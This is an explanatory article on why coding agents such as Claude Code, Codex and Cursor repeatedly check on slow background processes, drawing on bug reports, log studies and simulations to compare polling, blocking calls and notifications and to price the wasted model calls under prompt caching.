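# Why coding agents keep checking on background processes, and what it costs

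## What happens when a coding agent has to wait?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands in a terminal and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI all work this way. Many commands are slow. Compiling a large program, running a full set of tests or training a model can take minutes or hours, and often the agent cannot usefully continue without the result. Some agents spend that time repeatedly checking whether the process has finished. Each check requires running the model over the whole conversation so far, and nearly every one shows that the process is still running.

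Coding agents can spend most of their time waiting. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of an iPhone app. The model was working for 26% of that time. The rest went to tool calls, such as builds and interface tests, and to idle time between messages. One developer measured this on one project, with nothing running in parallel, and an agent classified the time, with an expected error of about 10%. A project with quick tests would give a very different share.

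### The agent loop

Every step of an agent's work involves three layers of software. According to *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, the model chooses the next step, the harness checks and routes it, and the operating system runs the process. The harness is the program around the model; Claude Code, for example, is a harness that calls the Claude models. The model writes a structured request for other software to carry out, and it "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

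The loop goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the history: its instructions, the user's messages, and every earlier tool call with its result.
2. The model runs once over that history and writes either a request for a tool or a final reply. This single run is a model call.
3. If the model requested a tool, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the result to the end of the history.
5. The harness calls the model again, now on the longer history.

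Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix some failing tests. In the first call, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it tells the user that the tests pass, and the loop stops because that reply contains no tool request. The input to the fourth call includes everything from the first three.

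*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's message to the final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. GitHub and Anthropic use the word for a single model call in their documentation, so "40 turns" can mean very different amounts of work in different products.

The harness resends the history because the model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless. A beta option now stores the conversation briefly on Anthropic's servers, which makes the request smaller, but the model still has to process the whole conversation.

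GitHub's *The agent loop* describes its harness as "purely mechanical". When the model calls a tool, the harness runs the tool and calls the model again, without checking whether the result warrants another call. A result that reads "still running" therefore triggers a model call, just as a finished build does.

### Why the model cannot sit and wait

A model call takes in text, outputs text, and ends. No part of the model keeps running afterward to monitor the terminal. If the next call comes twenty minutes later, the model starts again from the history, which shows the delay only if something in it records the time.

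The model also couldn't wait by writing a longer answer. In the ordinary loop, new input reaches it only at the start of a call, so if a build finished halfway through the answer, the result wouldn't reach the model until the next call. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) attribute this limit to how developers build and train models, on sequences and turn-based interaction. Their framework lets several streams of generation share memory, so new input can reach a model while it is still reasoning. They ran openly available Qwen models in it on video streams, video games and system monitoring, with no training for those tasks. The limit therefore comes from how today's products run their models, and it may not last, though Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI all run the sequential loop for now.

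So something other than the model has to handle the wait. A blocking tool call returns only when the command has finished or a time limit has run out, and the model's next call happens after that. A non-blocking call returns at once, or after a short pause, while the command continues in the background. The harness can then monitor the process and notify the model when it ends, or a separate script can do the monitoring. If neither does, the model has to check on the process itself.

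What happens just after a non-blocking call explains much of this behaviour. When an agent starts a build in the background, the tool returns and the harness calls the model again, although the build has barely begun. The model must respond, so it can take up other work if there is any, check on the build, or end the turn with a final reply. If it ends the turn in a harness that sends no notifications, the model won't be called again until the user types a message. Ending the turn can also kill the build. In Claude Code's non-interactive mode, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, background commands end shortly after the agent's final result. An agent with no other work and no notification to rely on therefore has a good reason to check, but this doesn't determine how often it should do so.

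### One build, three ways to wait

Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* offers all these options in one set of tools. One tool shows a job's current output and returns immediately. Another blocks until the job finishes or a time limit runs out. A setting named "recall" makes the harness send the agent a message with the output when the job finishes.

Take an invented case: an agent has changed some code and needs to know whether the project still builds, which takes just under twenty minutes. Ignore the few seconds that each model call lasts. With a blocking call, the log looks like this:

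- 0:00. Model call 1 requests the build. The harness starts it and keeps the tool call open.
- 0:00 to 20:00. The build runs, with no model calls.
- 20:00. The tool returns the output. Model call 2 reads it and reports to the user.

That makes two model calls. Now suppose the agent starts the build in the background and looks in once a minute:

- 0:00. Model call 1 starts the build. The tool returns a job number at once.
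- 0:00. Model call 2 requests a one-minute pause and then the latest output. At 1:00 the tool returns "still running".
- 1:00 to 20:00. Model calls 3 to 21 repeat the request nineteen times. The last result shows a finished build.
- 20:00. Model call 22 reads that result and reports to the user.

The total is 22 model calls, of which twenty were checks, and nineteen of those checks found nothing. With a notification:

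- 0:00. Model call 1 starts the build in the background and requests a message at the end. The tool returns a job number.
- 0:00. Model call 2 tells the user that the build is under way, which ends the turn.
- 0:00 to 20:00. The harness watches the process, with no model calls.
- 20:00. The harness adds the outcome to the history and starts a new turn. Model call 3 reads it and reports.

If the build took two hours, an agent using a blocking call would still need two model calls, and one waiting for a notification would still need three. An agent checking once a minute would need 122.

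Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, generalize this calculation. For a wait of length T and a pause of length p between checks, polling takes T/p checks, so the number of checks grows with the wait. The number of model calls does not grow with the wait in their own system, a shared task board where an agent leaves a note and then ends its turn. In a simulation with an artificial clock and a trivial job, the system used about three model calls per task whether the job lasted ten minutes or a day. A plain script that watched the job and called the agent once at the end needed only two. Hunt and colleagues also find, as in the invented build, that a blocking call uses one fewer model call than ending the turn and waking up later.

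However, a blocking call works only if the tool can wait as long as the build takes. The wait window is the longest time that one tool call may wait before control returns to the model. If the window is one minute, an agent that blocks every time needs 21 model calls for the build, only one fewer than the agent that polls. Blocking also prevents the agent from doing other work in the meantime, such as editing other files. Notification avoids both problems, but every wake-up requires a model call, so a harness that reports each line of build output would again lead to many model calls.

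Programmers have known this choice for decades from operating systems, where a waiting thread (one strand of a running program) can either sleep, or "block", until something wakes it, or "spin", testing a condition again and again. Hunt and colleagues compare an agent that stays running while it waits to "a thread spinning, not a thread blocked". Each check takes far more computation for the agent, though, because it reads its whole history each time, while a thread uses only a few processor cycles.

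### When checking becomes over-eager

Polling means checking repeatedly at intervals. Over-eager polling is checking more often than the length of the wait and the value of early news justify. Checking after three seconds is sensible for a server that starts in five, but wasteful for a twenty-minute build. An agent that should stop an expensive training run as soon as it goes wrong has more reason to check often than one whose user has gone to lunch.

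If an agent pauses for length p between checks, it learns that a build has finished p/2 late on average. For a 20-minute build, checking once a minute takes 20 checks and gives an average delay of 30 seconds. Checking every three seconds cuts that delay to 1.5 seconds but takes 400 checks. The extra 380 model calls save 28.5 seconds, which isn't worthwhile for most builds.

The three-second figure comes from *Agent guidance for long-running terminal commands*, a feature request on the forum of the code editor Cursor. A user reports that the agent re-reads the terminal about that often while a command runs, sometimes for many minutes. This is one user's complaint, but *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in agents watching web pages for a change, in tasks of up to ten minutes. When the agents had a "sleep" tool and could set its length themselves,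 they slept for very short stretches, such as five to ten seconds, or never slept. On the twenty-minute build, pauses like those would mean between 120 and 240 checks. The comparison is imperfect because a web page can change at any moment in a way that a compiler's progress does not.

Retrying a failed command can also look like over-eager polling in a log. When a test run fails because of a brief network fault and the agent starts it again, the new process does new work and may turn out differently, whereas a check only reads the state of a process that is still running. Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day* describes a case where both happened. Unreliable tests failed and ran again while an agent watched them, and each retry lengthened the wait and so led to more status checks. Checking less often would not have made the tests more reliable.

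The other lookalike is polling by an ordinary program. The engine in *Sema Code* (2026), a design for coding agents that developers can embed in other software, samples a background process's output at widening intervals and adds a notification to the agent's history when the process completes. In Claude Code, the model can write a small script that polls a remote test service, and the harness passes whatever the script prints to the model. Such a script could check the twenty-minute build every second, 1,200 times in all, without any model calls. The cost depends on how often the script prints. If it prints "still running" once a minute, the model has to read a status report every minute.

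Claude Code also leaves much of the decision to the model. Anthropic documents that Claude sets the time limit on a command and can choose to run it in the background. For recurring checks with no set interval, Claude schedules the next check itself or switches to a monitoring script, according to a release note from Anthropic (2026). The number of model calls depends on how the harness is built when there is only one way of waiting, but a model with several options picks one, and often the length of the pause too, so the same build in the same harness can take two model calls or four hundred.

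## What has been seen in deployed agents, and how common is it?

The clearest cases of excessive polling in real products come from users' complaints, and the most specific concerns Cursor. In early February 2026 a user posted the bug report *Repeated "Read Terminal" Causing Token Usage Explosion* (2026). The user had asked the agent to run a project's tests with Gradle, a build tool, and fix any that failed. While the tests ran, the agent repeatedly called a tool named "Read Terminal", although the output had not changed. That one prompt used 88 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, and cost $29. The model was Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, running in Cursor 2.4.27. According to the user, the same command on the same code had not caused the problem two weeks earlier.

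A member of Cursor's staff replied that this was "clearly a bug, not expected behavior", and suspected that an update had introduced a fault in the code that monitors the terminal. The staff member said other users had described similar extra polling, but none had reported a bill this large. When the staff member asked how often the reads happened, the user answered only that "Read Terminal" kept appearing while the tests ran. The thread later closed without a diagnosis.

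Without that interval, the numbers are hard to explain by a single short test run. The user gives the length of the tests as both two minutes and five. An agent that checked every three seconds for five minutes would make 100 checks, and to reach 88 million tokens, each check would have to use 880,000, which would require an enormous conversation history. The agent probably ran the tests several times and read and edited code in between, and the total covers all of it. The report is therefore good evidence that the agent polled, since the user watched it happen and the staff member accepted the account, but weaker evidence that polling caused the whole $29. Waiting alone can cost that much, though. Maldaner and colleagues recorded costs of up to $31.15 for one task when GPT-5.4, equipped with a sleep tool, had to watch for a change on a web page for as long as 40 minutes.

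In *Agent guidance for long-running terminal commands*, a Cursor user complained that the agent re-read the terminal about every three seconds. Cursor had started moving terminal commands to the background after a time limit, and the user could not turn this off. Each read used "Cache Read tokens", which are parts of the history that the provider has recently processed and bills at a reduced price. The user wanted the agent to wait longer between reads, up to 30 or 60 seconds, or to have a tool that waits for the command to finish.

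The request doesn't include a log or the model's name. Its text still ends with an offer to produce "a tougher one", so a chatbot wrote at least part of it. The three-second figure may therefore be an impression rather than a measurement. The $29 thread refers to this request, so both users may have run into the same fault.

A check can also mislead the agent. Finished commands still appear as running in Google's Antigravity, according to the user report *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*.

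*BOXBOX* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own harness, describes a milder version of the problem in an experimental system. An agent was trying to speed up Rust Clippy, which checks Rust code for mistakes. When it built the project and ran benchmarks, its terminal tool returned before some of the commands had finished, which led to more model calls "simply to continue waiting". After a review of the run, the tool's maximum wait was raised to 180 seconds. Because the tool returned before there was anything to report, the extra calls aren't evidence that the model checks more often than it needs to.

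### What the companies have said

Cursor's staff blamed Cursor's own monitoring code, not the model, which Google supplies. A laboratory's admission that its own agent checks too often would be a different kind of evidence, but there is none in the Claude Code release notes that Anthropic (2026) published between October 30 and November 10, 2026, or in the December 2025 and January 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026). These cover only a few weeks of two long records, so an admission may exist elsewhere. Release notes also usually list changes, not the problems behind them.

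There are indirect signs that developers are aware of the problem. Anthropic presents Monitor, the tool behind Claude Code's monitoring scripts, as a way "to skip polling altogether". This is the closest any of these company statements comes to an admission, and it gives no figures. OpenAI's changelog for December 2025 includes a change titled "collapse 'waiting' of unified_exec", which refers to the tool Codex uses to run commands. The title suggests that entries about waiting were cluttering the display, but the changelog gives no further detail.

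Another sign of polling is in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), which reprints the tool descriptions that one harness gives its model. One description includes the instruction "Do NOT schedule a short-interval wakeup to poll for background work you started". The developers may have added it because they saw models do this, or they may only have expected it. The instruction also doesn't show how often models would poll without it.

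### A count from one team's logs

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents check on background processes. It analyzes logs from six developers who build and run a commercial document-review product. The logs cover 107 interactive Claude Code sessions over three months and contain 52,953 shell calls (tool calls that run a command in the terminal). The agents issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running, about one for every 18 shell calls, or an average of 27 per session.

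Yang and colleagues do not say how many of these checks were excessive, and the average alone isn't enough to tell. Twenty-seven checks would be modest in an all-day session with a dozen long builds, but in a single four-minute build they would amount to one about every nine seconds. The count may also leave out a good deal of polling. An agent can find out whether a build has finished by reading the last lines of its log, and a command that does this is not purely a test of whether the process is alive.

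In the same logs, agents also waited in a cheaper way, by writing a shell loop that needs no model calls while it runs. The harness cut off 81 shell calls at a time limit, and two annotators, working independently, both classified 27 of them as such loops. The agent was waiting for a build, for a background task's output file, or for a CI pipeline, a service that automatically builds and tests each change to the code. The method was sensible in these 27 cases, but the wait outlasted the limit. Loops that finished in time do not appear among the timeouts, so agents may have used the method far more than 27 times.

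These figures come from one team using one product, and they don't separate the models it used. But they cover ordinary work, and nobody selected the sessions because something had gone wrong. They show that Claude Code routinely checks on processes when working for this team, which forum complaints alone could not have shown.

### Benchmarks of wasted work

Two larger studies looked for waste in agents' logs, and either might have been expected to give a rate for polling.

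In *ProcCtrlBench*, He, Jia and colleagues (2026) set out to grade how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. They took 200 cases from existing benchmarks: 100 from SWE-bench Verified, 60 from TerminalBench and 40 from AndroidBench. They compared eleven combinations of agent and model, with Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Qoder as the agents. Their software converts each agent's log into a common format and searches it for eleven types of defect. To test the software against human judgment, two people also labeled every case by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

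One of the defects is "Duplicate Step", repeating a very similar tool call when nothing of substance has changed. Examples include reopening the same part of a file, rerunning nearly the same search, and making repeated status checks "without meaningful environmental change". The last example describes excessive polling quite well. The detector for Duplicate Step had a trigger rate of 0.38, which presumably means it fired in 38% of cases. Of what it flagged, 86% matched the human labels, and it found 85% of what the humans had marked. The false alarms and misses are nearly equal in number, so the true share should also be close to 38%.

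The 38% combines status checks with repeated searches and file reads, so none of this gives a rate for polling. It isn't a safe upper limit either, because the definition exempts "time-varying commands", whose results depend on when the agent runs them, and a check on a running build arguably qualifies. The human labelers applied an exemption of some kind to Duplicate Step at a rate of 0.08. Polling could be in the 38%, among the exemptions, or in both.

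In the second study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,200 runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a known problem in an open-source Python project. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a simpler research harness called mini-SWE-agent with three different models. They found three wasteful habits, none of which was checking on a background process: agents reread code, rewrote nearly identical scripts, and reran the same tests without changing the fix in between. Together these habits accounted for between 6.86% of the cost of a task (Claude Code) and 22.75% (mini-SWE-agent running Qwen-3.5 Plus).

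The list does not include polling. The closest behavior is rerunning tests. In one case, Claude Code ran the same Django test eight times and got the same error each time, but it was retrying the test, not checking on a background process.

It would be a mistake to conclude that polling is rare, because the study had little chance of finding it:

- Hu and colleagues sorted every action under 18 labels, such as reading code, running tests and reviewing a patch. No label covers waiting or checking on a process.
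- Three of their four set-ups used mini-SWE-agent, which kills a command after 30 seconds in the version that Yang and colleagues tested. If the same limit applied in this study, an agent would rarely have had a command still running to check on, unless it had deliberately put one in the background.
- Each task had a spending limit of $3. A run like the one in the $29 Cursor report would have stopped at about a tenth of that bill.

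The tasks were also cheap by comparison. Claude Code averaged about 55 cents per task on a separate set of 200 tasks from the same benchmark. Long waits would be likely in longer and more interactive tasks, which Hu and colleagues leave to future work. Half of the cases in *ProcCtrlBench* also come from SWE-bench Verified, so the same doubt applies to that part of the study.

### Why there is no rate per model

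Measuring how often a model checks too much requires a standard for what is too much. *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (Sochat and Milroy, 2026) shows how far this depends on the instructions. In the study, a Gemini-based agent turned written requests into jobs for a computing cluster, in 432 runs with different wordings. The agent commonly asked for information about its job twice, to confirm that the job had gone from pending to running.

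The experiment required this checking, so it doesn't show that the agent tends to over-check. The agent had to make at least two observations before it could finish, and if it tried to finish sooner, the software reminded it to verify its work. It also had to confirm that the job had been running for at least ten seconds. An ordinary program then waited for the job to end and collected the log. The agent never faced a long wait, so the study can't show what it would have done during one.

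Sochat and Milroy report that their agent sometimes checked the job queue (20.8%) or the state of the cluster's resources (12.0%) when the task didn't require it. They decline to call this an error, because they had not told the agent to minimize its calls. That is reasonable for their experiment, where an extra check cost little. A Cursor user with a $29 bill would probably see such checks differently, even though that user hadn't asked for fewer calls either.

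How often tool calls fail to return normally varies with the harness. Yang and colleagues also examined 39 sets of results submitted to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of terminal tasks, and counted the calls in which the command was still running when the tool reported back, had moved to the background, or had hit a limit. In harnesses that connect the agent to a simulated terminal, these made up 6.6% of calls and affected 40.2% of attempts at a task. In harnesses that simply collect the command's output through a pipe, they made up 0.7% of calls and affected 8.5% of attempts.

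Not all of those calls would have led an agent to poll, because some of the commands had died and others were waiting for input that nobody was going to give. The submissions also used different models. But an agent can only check on a command that is still running, and the number of opportunities to do so seems to differ severalfold between harnesses. A model that polls often in one product might rarely have the chance in another, so a polling rate for "Gemini 3 Flash" or "Claude Sonnet 4.6" means little unless the harness is also named.

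No one can work out a rate from the complaints either. People post after a shock, such as $29 for one prompt or the $800 a day that Kilo describes, and no one knows how many uneventful sessions go unreported. A user on a flat monthly subscription might never notice the extra checks. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The $29 report concerns a version of Cursor from January 2026. Hu and colleagues tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic added a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, to Claude Code in November.

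These sources show that deployed agents poll, that one team's agents did so routinely, and that the cost can be high. Measuring how often each model polls would require running the same slow commands with several models in one harness, and recording when each check happened and what it returned. He and colleagues have done part of this by running four models in Claude Code and four in OpenCode on the same 200 cases. They would still need to count status checks separately from other repeated steps, and to use tasks in which the agent has to wait.

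## What does one more check cost?

The model rereads its whole history at every check, so the cost of a check depends mostly on how much work the agent did before it started waiting.

*TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting how many tokens an agent will use, describes an agent that had to answer a question about a long document. Its first call took in 129,714 tokens. The agent had an answer at once but could not save it because a file with that name already existed. Replacing the file and checking the result brought the total to six calls, which used 787,465 tokens. Of those, 778,284 came from reading the original input six times. None of these calls was spent waiting, but a status check also makes the agent reread its earlier input.

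### How the cost grows

Take again a wait of length T with a pause of length p between checks, which makes n = T/p checks. A model call over the history as it stood at the start of the wait costs c. Each check also leaves a request and a reply in the history, and every later check has to read them. Let h be the extra cost of reading one such pair. Hunt and colleagues put the cost of the first check at c + h, the second at c + 2h, and so on up to c + nh. The total is:

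nc + h(1 + 2 + … + n) = nc + hn(n + 1)/2

The nc term grows in proportion to the number of checks, and the other term grows roughly with the square of that number. For a twenty-minute build, the total is 40c + 820h with a check every 30 seconds and 400c + 80,200h with a check every 3 seconds. Making ten times as many checks therefore multiplies the c term by 10 and the h term by about 98. Doubling the wait T has the same effect as halving the pause p between checks, because the total depends only on T/p.

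How much the squared part matters in practice depends on the ratio of c to h, because the two parts become equal after about 2c/h checks. An agent that starts waiting with a short history reaches that point quickly. With a long history, c is large, and the total can stay nearly proportional to the number of checks for hundreds of checks.

The costs of the alternatives to polling are easier to calculate. These figures exclude the call that starts the job, which every method needs. A blocking call (a "held call" in Hunt and colleagues' terms) costs c if the job finishes within the wait window, and fails otherwise. A notification costs 2c however long the wait, so polling costs more than a notification once it takes more than two checks.

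### A simulated day of waiting

Hunt and colleagues checked the shape of this formula in their simulation, over 400 runs with one small commercial model playing every agent. The job took between ten minutes and 24 hours of simulated time and then returned a six-character code, and a run succeeded only if the agent's final reply contained the code. They compared five strategies:

- Naive polling: the agent checks every 15 minutes and keeps its whole history.
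- Stateless polling: the agent checks on the same schedule, but the model sees only the current status.
- Held call: the agent blocks inside one tool call, which Hunt and colleagues assumed would time out after 60 minutes.
- External watcher: a plain script watches the job and calls the agent once, at the end.
- Board: the agent leaves a note saying what it is waiting for, and a second model matches the finished job to the note and wakes the agent.

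The table gives the mean number of tokens per task.

| Strategy | 10 min | 1 h | 4 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive polling | 273 | 925 | 6,169 | 41,273 | 152,025 |
| Stateless polling | 198 | 626 | 2,089 | 5,993 | 11,881 |
| Held call | 288 | 893 (failed) | 874 (failed) | 884 (failed) | 888 (failed) |
| External watcher | 203 | 204 | 202 | 205 | 212 |
| Board | 915 | 922 | 947 | 897 | 923 |

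Between the shortest job and the longest, naive polling went from one check to 96, and its token use rose 557-fold. Stateless polling made the same checks, but its token use rose only 60-fold, so most of the increase for naive polling came from rereading earlier checks. The naive figures fit the formula reasonably well with c at about 110 tokens and h at about 30, so the squared part overtakes the other after six or seven checks.

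Naive polling used less than a third as many tokens as the board at ten minutes. The two were level at one hour, after four checks, and at 24 hours polling used 165 times as many tokens as the board. The formula gives a crossover at two checks, but it came later here because the board needs a third model call and the agent has to write its note.

The plain watcher used fewer tokens than the board at every length, at about 205 per task. It also woke the agent sooner, after 1.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 for the board. Hunt and colleagues accept that the board is not the way to wait that uses the fewest tokens, but they defend it on other grounds, such as letting an agent describe in ordinary prose what it is waiting for. In a separate test, the board also missed some wake-ups, which the table leaves out.

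They list several limitations. They used one small model on a deliberately trivial task and did not tune the board's prompts. They simulated the board instead of measuring their production system, and they assumed the 60-minute limit on a held call. They used tokens as a stand-in for cost, ignoring differences in price.

The 165-fold figure shouldn't be applied to a coding agent, because these simulated agents started with histories of a few hundred tokens at most. An agent that starts with 100,000 tokens of history and adds 250 at each check would read about 36 times as many tokens in 96 checks as in three calls over the same history. That is still a lot of waste, but most of it comes from the number of checks, and little from rereading what earlier checks added.

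Tests of real agents support this. When Maldaner and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a sleep tool, the median task cost $1.17 when tasks lasted up to ten minutes and $4.65 when they lasted up to forty, so cost looks roughly proportional to waiting time. With a tool that monitored the page itself and called a model only to judge changes, the medians were $0.23 and $0.48. The comparison is slightly imprecise because 44 of the 100 longer tasks failed with the sleep tool, mostly because the agent gave up too early, which saves money.

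One estimate is far lower. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs machine-learning experiments around the clock and makes no model calls while a job trains. It estimates that this system costs $0.08 to $0.16 a day, compared with $1.60 for a "conventional polling agent" that checks every five minutes, 276 times in all. The figures seem to be calculated rather than measured, because each check uses exactly 2,000 tokens. They also assume that the agent's history stays tiny. A coding agent with 100,000 tokens of history would read fifty times as much at each check.

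### Cached input

Rereading costs less than this suggests, because providers can reuse some earlier computation. As a model processes text, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The provider can store these results for a while and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text, which is then called cached input. If anything in the history changes, the provider has to process everything after that point again.

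Polling suits the cache very well because each check repeats the previous request word for word, adds a few lines at the end, and arrives soon afterwards.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of ordinary input and $0.20 per million for cached input, a fortieth of the price. Storing new text costs more than ordinary input, at $10 per million tokens for a five-minute cache and $16 for a one-hour cache. Output costs $40 per million. On most older Claude models, cached input costs a tenth of the ordinary price.

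As Bolin notes in writing about Codex, cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. But the provider still charges for every cached token on every call, so the cost formula keeps its squared term, at a lower price per token. In the agent logs that *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* examines, cached input made up 53% to 73% of the cost of the longest sessions. Among sessions with similar amounts of history, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

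### Pricing the twenty-minute build

Suppose the agent waiting for the twenty-minute build has a history of 100,000 tokens. This size is realistic, since the same paper uses two public collections of Claude Code and Codex sessions, which average 99,000 and 140,000 tokens. Suppose also that each check adds 250 tokens, 150 written by the model and 100 returned by the tool, and that the history stays in the cache throughout. This example excludes the calls that start the build and report the result.

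At Fable 5.2 prices, a check made at the start of the wait costs 2.85 cents:

- 2 cents to read 100,000 cached tokens
- 0.25 cents to store 250 new ones
- 0.6 cents for 150 tokens of output

Each later check costs 0.005 cents more than the one before. The table also prices the build on GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2 for input and output, but twice as much for cached input, at $0.40 per million tokens.

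| Time between checks | Checks | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 400 | $15.40 | $27.40 |
| 30 seconds | 40 | $1.18 | $2.02 |
| 1 minute | 20 | $0.58 | $0.99 |
| 4 minutes | 5 | $0.14 | $0.24 |

The three-second row is roughly an upper bound on cost, because a model call takes a few seconds and a real agent would fit in fewer checks. By the table's figures, checking every three seconds on Fable 5.2 costs almost $15 more than checking once a minute and saves an average of 28.5 seconds.

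Of the $15.40, about $11.40 pays for 400 checks at the starting price and about $4 pays for rereading the earlier checks. The rereading cost grows with the square of the number of checks, but it would overtake the other part only after some 1,100 checks, or nearly an hour at this rate. For an agent with a long history, a useful rule of thumb for the total cost is therefore the number of checks times the price of one call. Rereading is a larger share of the cost when the history is short. If the agent started from 10,000 tokens, the same 400 checks would cost about $8.20, and almost half of that would pay for rereading.

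These totals depend heavily on the cache discount. If cached tokens for Fable 5.2 cost a tenth of its ordinary input price, as they do for most older Claude models, the 400 checks would cost about $51. Without caching, they would cost about $480.

### When the cache runs out

By default, Anthropic keeps a cached history for five minutes, and each use renews it for free. The five minutes start when a request begins, so they include the time the model spends writing its answer.

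With a five-minute cache, an agent can spend more by waiting than by checking. Suppose it starts the build and makes no calls for twenty minutes. The cache has expired by then, so the next call must process all 100,000 tokens again. That costs $0.80 at the ordinary input price, or $1.00 if the harness caches the history again for later calls. Reading the history from an unexpired cache would have cost 2 cents. Waiting therefore costs more than checking every four minutes, or even every minute. Polling costs more than waiting only if the checks are less than about 36 seconds apart.

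The worst interval is one slightly longer than the cache lasts. Four checks at five-minute intervals cost about $4.05 because each requires processing the whole history again, while five checks at four-minute intervals cost $0.14. Claude Code's description of its tool for scheduling a later wake-up, reprinted in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, includes the warning "Don't pick 300s". It also includes advice to wait either at most 270 seconds or at least 1,200, so that if the cache does expire, the pause is much longer.

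If an agent checks every four minutes to keep the cache warm, then after a little over two hours the checks will have cost as much as letting the cache expire once. On an overnight training run, it is therefore cheaper to let it expire.

All of this depends on how long the cache lasts. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports lifetimes from five minutes to 24 hours across providers. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI keeps the cache for at least 30 minutes by default. After a silent twenty-minute wait on GPT-6.2 Astra, the next call would therefore still read from the cache, for 4 cents, and polling to keep the cache from expiring would waste money.

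In Claude Code, the cache lifetime depends on how the user pays. According to Anthropic, the main conversation gets a one-hour cache on a subscription while the user stays within the plan's included usage. Users who pay through an API key or with extra usage credits get five minutes. Subagents, which are helper agents with their own histories, also get five minutes, even on a subscription. Users can choose the one-hour lifetime instead. Storing 100,000 tokens for an hour costs $1.60 instead of $1.00, and the extra 60 cents pays for itself the first time a wait lasts more than five minutes but less than an hour.

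A held call can also outlast the cache. When a background subagent runs a shell command for more than three minutes, Claude Code now moves the command to the background "so the prompt cache doesn't expire while it runs" (Anthropic, 2026, release notes for November 4). This adds a model call, which for the agent in the example would cost about 3 cents and might save a dollar. The call keeps the cache alive for only five more minutes, so a twenty-minute build would still outlast it unless the subagent had other work to do or checked again.

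### Why token counts mislead

On Fable 5.2, the agent that checks every three seconds uses about 60 million tokens in twenty minutes. This costs $15.40, because 99.7% of the tokens are cached. At the ordinary input price they would cost $480, so a user who saw only the token count could overestimate the cost thirtyfold.

One Codex user confused the two figures, then corrected the mistake. *GPT-5.6*, the user's report on OpenAI's forum about events in July 2026, describes about 25,660 model calls that produced none of the images the agents were supposed to make. According to the user's analysis of the logs, the sessions "kept polling and waiting on image state". The user first reported 9.31 billion "billed tokens", then found that 97.9% of them were cached.

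OpenAI charges a tenth of the ordinary price for cached input on most models from GPT-5.6 onward. If the remaining 2.1% was ordinary input, all the tokens together would cost about 12% of what they would at the ordinary price. Cached tokens were so numerous that they would still account for more than four-fifths of that reduced cost, so it would also be wrong to ignore them when judging what a polling agent has wasted.

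The 88 million tokens in the $29 Cursor report cost about 33 cents per million, and the 60 million in the example cost about 26 cents per million, even though one used Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive models on sale, and the other used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap one. A token count is a poor guide to cost unless you also know the model and how the tokens split between cached input, new input and output. Anthropic's API returns these counts separately with every response, so a harness can show them.

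### Costs that do not appear on the bill

People on a subscription don't pay per token, but their usage is limited. The Codex user's allowance ran out about sixteen hours after it reset. It isn't clear how much of that was due to polling. The user suspected a fault that kept restarting sessions, and the 2.1% of tokens that were not cached still came to nearly 200 million. On Anthropic's API, cached tokens do not count against the rate limit, which caps how much a customer can send in a given time, but subscriptions may count them differently.

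Polling also lengthens the history. The 400 checks in the example add 100,000 tokens, doubling its length. Every later call in the session costs 2 cents more, so another hundred calls after the build finished would add $2. A longer history can also cross a price threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much per token once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the agent in the example would exceed that limit with its first check. For the GPT models tested in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, the price doubles for input above 272,000 tokens.

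Hunt and colleagues add that models use a long history less reliably, in ways that are hard to predict. Their waiting simulation did not test this, so it is still unclear how much several hundred "still running" messages would harm an agent's later work.

When a history gets too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the history passes a set number of tokens, and an agent that polls heavily will reach that number sooner. The summary may omit useful details about the code to make room for a record of polling. Because the summary replaces the old messages, the provider can also no longer reuse the part of the cache that held them.

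Making the summary also costs money, because the model must reread the history to write it. For the agent's 200,000 tokens after 400 checks, that reading would cost 4 cents with Fable 5.2 if the history were still cached and $1.60 if the cache had expired. Since late October, Claude Code has prepared a summary when a conversation of 200,000 tokens or more sits idle in the VS Code editor or its desktop app. It uses that summary for the user's next message if the cache has expired by then.

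## How do the tools shape the waiting?

The cost of a wait depends mostly on the number of checks, which both the model and its tools influence. The tools set the shortest and longest wait that one call can cover, what a check returns, and whether a process keeps running after the agent stops monitoring it.

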